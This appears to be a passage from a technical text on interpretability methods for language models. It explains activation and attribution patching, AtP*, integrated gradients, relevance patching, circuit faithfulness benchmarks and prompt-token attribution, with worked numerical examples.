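Activation patching is therefore occlusion inside the network, with the other prompt as the baseline. The replacement is a value that the component takes for a sensible text, so it is less artificial than a grey square or a zero. However, the second prompt still determines what the scores mean. A head that only detects that a name should come next does the same for both prompts, so patching it changes nothing. The direction also matters, because putting the second prompt's activation into the first run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer, while the reverse tests whether it is enough to restore that answer.

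The main difficulty with patching is that every swap needs its own forward pass. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between components in the smallest version of GPT-2. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch.

### Estimating a swap from a slope

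Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let n be a component's activation on the first prompt, n′ its activation on the second and L the output to explain. The exact effect of the swap is L(n′) − L(n). The tangent at n gives

L(n′) ≈ L(n) + (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

Subtracting L(n) from both sides leaves the estimate

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

An activation usually consists of many numbers, so the method multiplies each number's change by its slope and adds up the products. Two forward passes give n and n′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every slope, so the method needs three passes instead of billions.

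Hanna and colleagues point out that the attribution patching formula is essentially gradient × input with a baseline. The method therefore uses a sensitivity to estimate a contribution, and the estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly between n and n′.

Attention layers often break this condition. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens with scores of 8 and 0, and its output is 10 times the weight on the first token. The softmax gives that token a weight of 0.9997. If swapping in the second prompt's score lowers the first score to −2, the weight falls to 0.119 and the output falls by 10 · 0.880, or about 8.8. But the softmax is almost flat at a score of 8, with a slope of 0.000335, so attribution patching estimates the change in output as 10 · 0.000335 · (−10), or about −0.03. This estimate is more than 250 times too small, and a search for important components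 that relied on it would miss this one.

Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia, a family of language models. Many of the components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patching changed the attention weights a lot. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly with the swapped query or key and uses the slope only for the rest of the model. In the example, AtP\* multiplies the true change in weight, −0.880, by 10 and gets the right answer. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

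A second failure occurs when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through a later layer, for a total of 0.2. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 4% too large, the estimated total is 5 − 4.992 = 0.008. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer responsible for the −4.8, the estimate is 5. In a network with 20 layers, the neuron's final score would be about 0.27. This is close to 0.2 only by coincidence, but it is large enough for someone to notice the neuron and patch it.

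The evidence for this second explanation is less complete. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose effects plain attribution patching badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effects, which suggests strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths.

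### Using the estimate as a filter

Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect, then patch them in that order to measure their true effects. Patching exposes any overestimate, so the errors that matter are underestimates that put important components far down the list. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching needed fewer than all the alternatives that patch components in groups or random subsets, and AtP\* usually needed fewer still.

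The additional backward passes helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel for one pair often don't cancel for another. In that case, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons. They are less confident about using it for whole layers, where activations change more and a linear approximation is less accurate.

A further check looks for important components that the ranking may have missed. It patches random subsets of the remaining components and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. If the difference is reliably small, the component probably has no large effect. This works best when components do not interact much. When there is enough compute for some patching, combining it with gradients seems better than relying on gradients alone or on a small sample of patches.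 But the experiments evaluate rankings, so they do not show that the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

### Connections and circuits

Many researchers want to find a circuit, a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna and colleagues test a circuit by replacing the activations on all other connections with those from the second prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is 1 if the model performs as it did before the replacement, and 0 if it performs as it does on the second prompt.

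Their method applies integrated gradients to the connections. It blends the two prompts' token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model) in five steps and averages the slopes. If the attention score in the example moved evenly from −2 to 8, the five slopes would average 0.075, for an estimated effect of −7.5. This is much closer to −8.8 than the single-slope estimate was.

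Attribution patching can't use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after a swap. The divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every connection. Averaging also makes this measure usable, because the gradient is not zero at the blended prompts.

On six tasks with GPT-2, the circuits from averaged slopes were as faithful as those from single slopes or more so, but how much they gained varied by task:

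- For completing a date range such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, faithfulness rose by about 0.1 for small circuits.
- For naming the country of a capital city, it rose by at least 0.2.
- For matching a verb to its subject, the single-slope circuits had no faithfulness at all until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because many of the selected heads had no incoming connections in the circuit.
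- For the task with Michael and Jessica, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

The averaged scores correlated with real patching at above 0.8 on every task, more strongly than single slopes did. However, their errors were not consistently smaller, and they ranked the full set of connections less accurately. They were better at picking the few dozen most important connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

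Real patching is also an imperfect standard for circuits. It scores connections one at a time, while the faithfulness test removes thousands together. Like occlusion with duplicates, it can also make a component look unimportant, because later components sometimes compensate for the swap. On a task about naming categories, such as "gems" for diamonds, averaged gradients of the divergence produced a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections, which neither version of real patching did. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may omit components that work against the right answer.

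### Replacing the slope

Relevance patching keeps attribution patching's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. *RelP* compared the two methods on 100 prompt pairs like the one with Michael and Jessica, in eight models from four families. Relevance patching's scores correlated better with real patching throughout. The largest improvement was in GPT-2 Large's MLPs, the blocks in each layer that process every token separately, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Both methods take three passes. In a small Pythia model, relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

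The largest improvements were for MLP outputs and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Kramár and colleagues expected a single slope to do worst on coarse components like these. Part of the improvement may come from how LRP handles normalisation, the step that rescales activations. LRP treats the rescaling factor as a constant, which Nanda had already recommended for attribution patching, according to Kramár and colleagues.

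The attention rule listed in *RelP* treats the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. This avoids the unreliable slope of the softmax, but it also ignores any effect that a query or key has through the weights, which is the entire effect in the worked example.

| Method | Estimated effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| Real patching | −8.8 |
| Attribution patching | −0.03 |
| AtP\*, with the softmax recomputed | −8.8 |
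| Integrated gradients, five steps along the score | −7.5 |
| Relevance patching, with fixed attention weights | 0 |

The correlations in *RelP* are for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, so they do not contradict the zero relevance given to queries and keys. Relevance patching is a reasonable way to find the heads that write useful information, but explaining why a head attended to one name and not the other requires a method that lets the attention weights change.

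### A common benchmark

These studies use different tasks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to address this. Its circuit track covers sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The language models range from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

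If m is the logit difference that measures the behaviour, the faithfulness of a circuit C in the network N is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the model with every component patched. Mueller and colleagues compute f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways. One score is the area under the curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the full model.

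The two scores can disagree. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might reach f = 1.2, just as part of the porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole. This improves the first score and worsens the second. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid, since a researcher may want to find either what produces a behaviour or the full mechanism, including the parts that oppose it.

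Attribution methods, which include the gradient estimates, and learned masks over components did best in the benchmark's circuit track. Mask learning can account for interactions because it searches for components that work together, while attribution patching scores each component separately. The success of both groups is good evidence that gradients are useful for finding circuits. It is weaker evidence that any one score equals the effect of a swap, because the benchmark tests sets of connections.

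The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. Combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions. Both results would make sense if slopes vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

### Scoring the words of a prompt

Estimates are less necessary for the tokens of a short prompt, because removing them one at a time takes only one run per token. But prompts can be long. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI agents, with an average of 12,374 input tokens. For an input of that length, removing each token in turn would take 12,374 runs to explain a single output token, while a gradient still takes one backward pass.

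ContextCite (2024) reduces the computation that removal requires by applying LIME's approach to long texts. It splits a language model's context into parts such as sentences, deletes random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the log-odds of the language model's original answer.

ContextCite's fit penalises nonzero weights, on the assumption that an answer depends on only a few sentences. If 5 sentences out of 500 matter, far fewer than 500 runs may be enough to find them. The method needs no gradients, and text with a few sentences missing usually still reads naturally. Like LIME, ContextCite works less well if the sentences interact strongly.

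Tan and colleagues tested gradient-based scores on 60 failures of Qwen3 models, from benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, programming and agent tasks. They ranked the input tokens by how much each one supported the first wrong token in the answer, then masked the highest-ranked ones until the model no longer preferred that wrong token.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Failures where the preference changed |
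|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Tan and colleagues call such a change a fix, but the new preferred token did not have to be correct. The comparison does not include a random ranking, so it is unclear how easily masking a few random tokens would have changed the preference. It also omits gradient × input, so the advantage of the LRP methods could come simply from multiplying by the input.

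Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found much smaller differences between methods. They examined an existing test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which favours methods that give high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for preserving the output, while DeepLIFT kept 20 words and got 0.087. They therefore raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words.

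With this correction, no method was clearly best at preserving the output of the Llama and Mistral models tested. The plain gradient did as well as Value Zeroing, a removal method that measures the effect of zeroing tokens' internal representations and takes many more runs. The gradient averaged 0.500 on one model and 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.495 and 0.463 for Value Zeroing and 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores.

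That result is weaker than it sounds, because the methods beat random scores only when they kept more than half of the words. In the opposite test, which removes high-scoring words, random scores did slightly better on average than Value Zeroing on one model and the plain gradient on the other. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the methods rank the top words badly or the tasks need a lot of context. If the tasks do need a lot of context, no ranking could do well with only a few words.

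### Which output to explain

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so explaining a difference between two logits makes even more sense than it does with images. Tan and colleagues explain the logit of the wrong token minus that of a better one. In one case, they asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", so they explained the logit of the comma minus that of "and". The gradient gave its highest scores to largely irrelevant words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while the LRP methods gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas".

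The comparison requires a suitable alternative token. Tan and colleagues accepted only tokens that would have put the answer back on the right path, and they applied a few other conditions, which left 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. The 60 test cases came from these. For 12 cases, they also tried three other pairs of tokens. On average, 7.5 of the ten words that most supported the wrong token stayed the same, so the choice of alternative may matter less than having one.

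Some errors do not come from any word in the prompt. In one mathematics problem, the model had to continue 1.0175²⁰ after "1.4" and ranked "0" above the correct "1". The prompt contained every number it needed, but the multiplication went wrong inside the network. Input scores can't locate such an error, and many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even when Tan and colleagues traced relevance through the layers.

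### What replaces a missing word

Text cannot be changed by a tiny amount, as a pixel's brightness can. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that without access to embeddings, the smallest possible change to a token is to swap it for another token. With access, one can compute a gradient with respect to an embedding, but a tiny step in its direction leads to a point that corresponds to no word. The gradient therefore does not directly show what any edit to the text would do.

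Removal has its own problem, because something must take the place of the removed words. Huang and Chan replace them with all-zero embeddings and divide the resulting change in output by the change from zeroing the entire input. For one model on a set of yes-or-no questions, the average ratios in the removal test ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4. On average, removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that zeros only take information away.

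Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement. They average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how probable the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. The score of a token is

log [ P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

Suppose a model given the prompt "The capital of France is" assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.9, which drops to 0.01 if "France" is replaced with any other country. When "France" is hidden, the model gives that word a probability of 0.2. The average probability of "Paris" is then 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.01 = 0.188, so the score for "France" is log(0.9/0.188), or about 1.6. If an earlier sentence raises the probability of "France" to 0.95, the average rises to 0.856 and the score falls to about 0.05.

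As with other kinds of conditional removal, the low score does not mean the model ignores the word. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, since an exact average requires the answer's probability for every possible replacement of every prompt token.

### One score for a long answer

An answer of several paragraphs is a sequence of hundreds of predictions. One can explain a single token, as Tan and colleagues do, but they acknowledge that this doesn't suit errors that build up over several steps. ContextCite and Shilpika and colleagues instead use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. On a log scale, the product becomes a sum:

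log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

If a prompt word makes the first sentence of an answer more probable and the second less probable by the same amount, its total effect is zero. Huang and Chan compute scores at every fifth token of a long answer and average the test results. Keeping the scores separate would show where in the answer a word mattered, but would make the explanation much longer.

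The sum also holds the original answer fixed. Suppose the answer is "Paris. It lies on the Seine." Once the answer contains "Paris", "Seine" is probable even if "France" is missing from the prompt. "France" therefore gets credit for the first word and very little for the second sentence, although the model would probably have written a different second sentence if "France" had been missing from the start.

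Rauba and colleagues measure such effects by replacing a token with several of its nearest neighbours, sampling many answers to each version, and comparing their meanings with those of answers to the original prompt. They also compare the original answers with each other, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. For a prompt of 100 tokens, with 5 neighbours per token and 20 answers per version, this requires 10,000 new answers. An ordinary gradient can't directly replace this sampling, because the model chooses each token in a discrete step that can't be differentiated.
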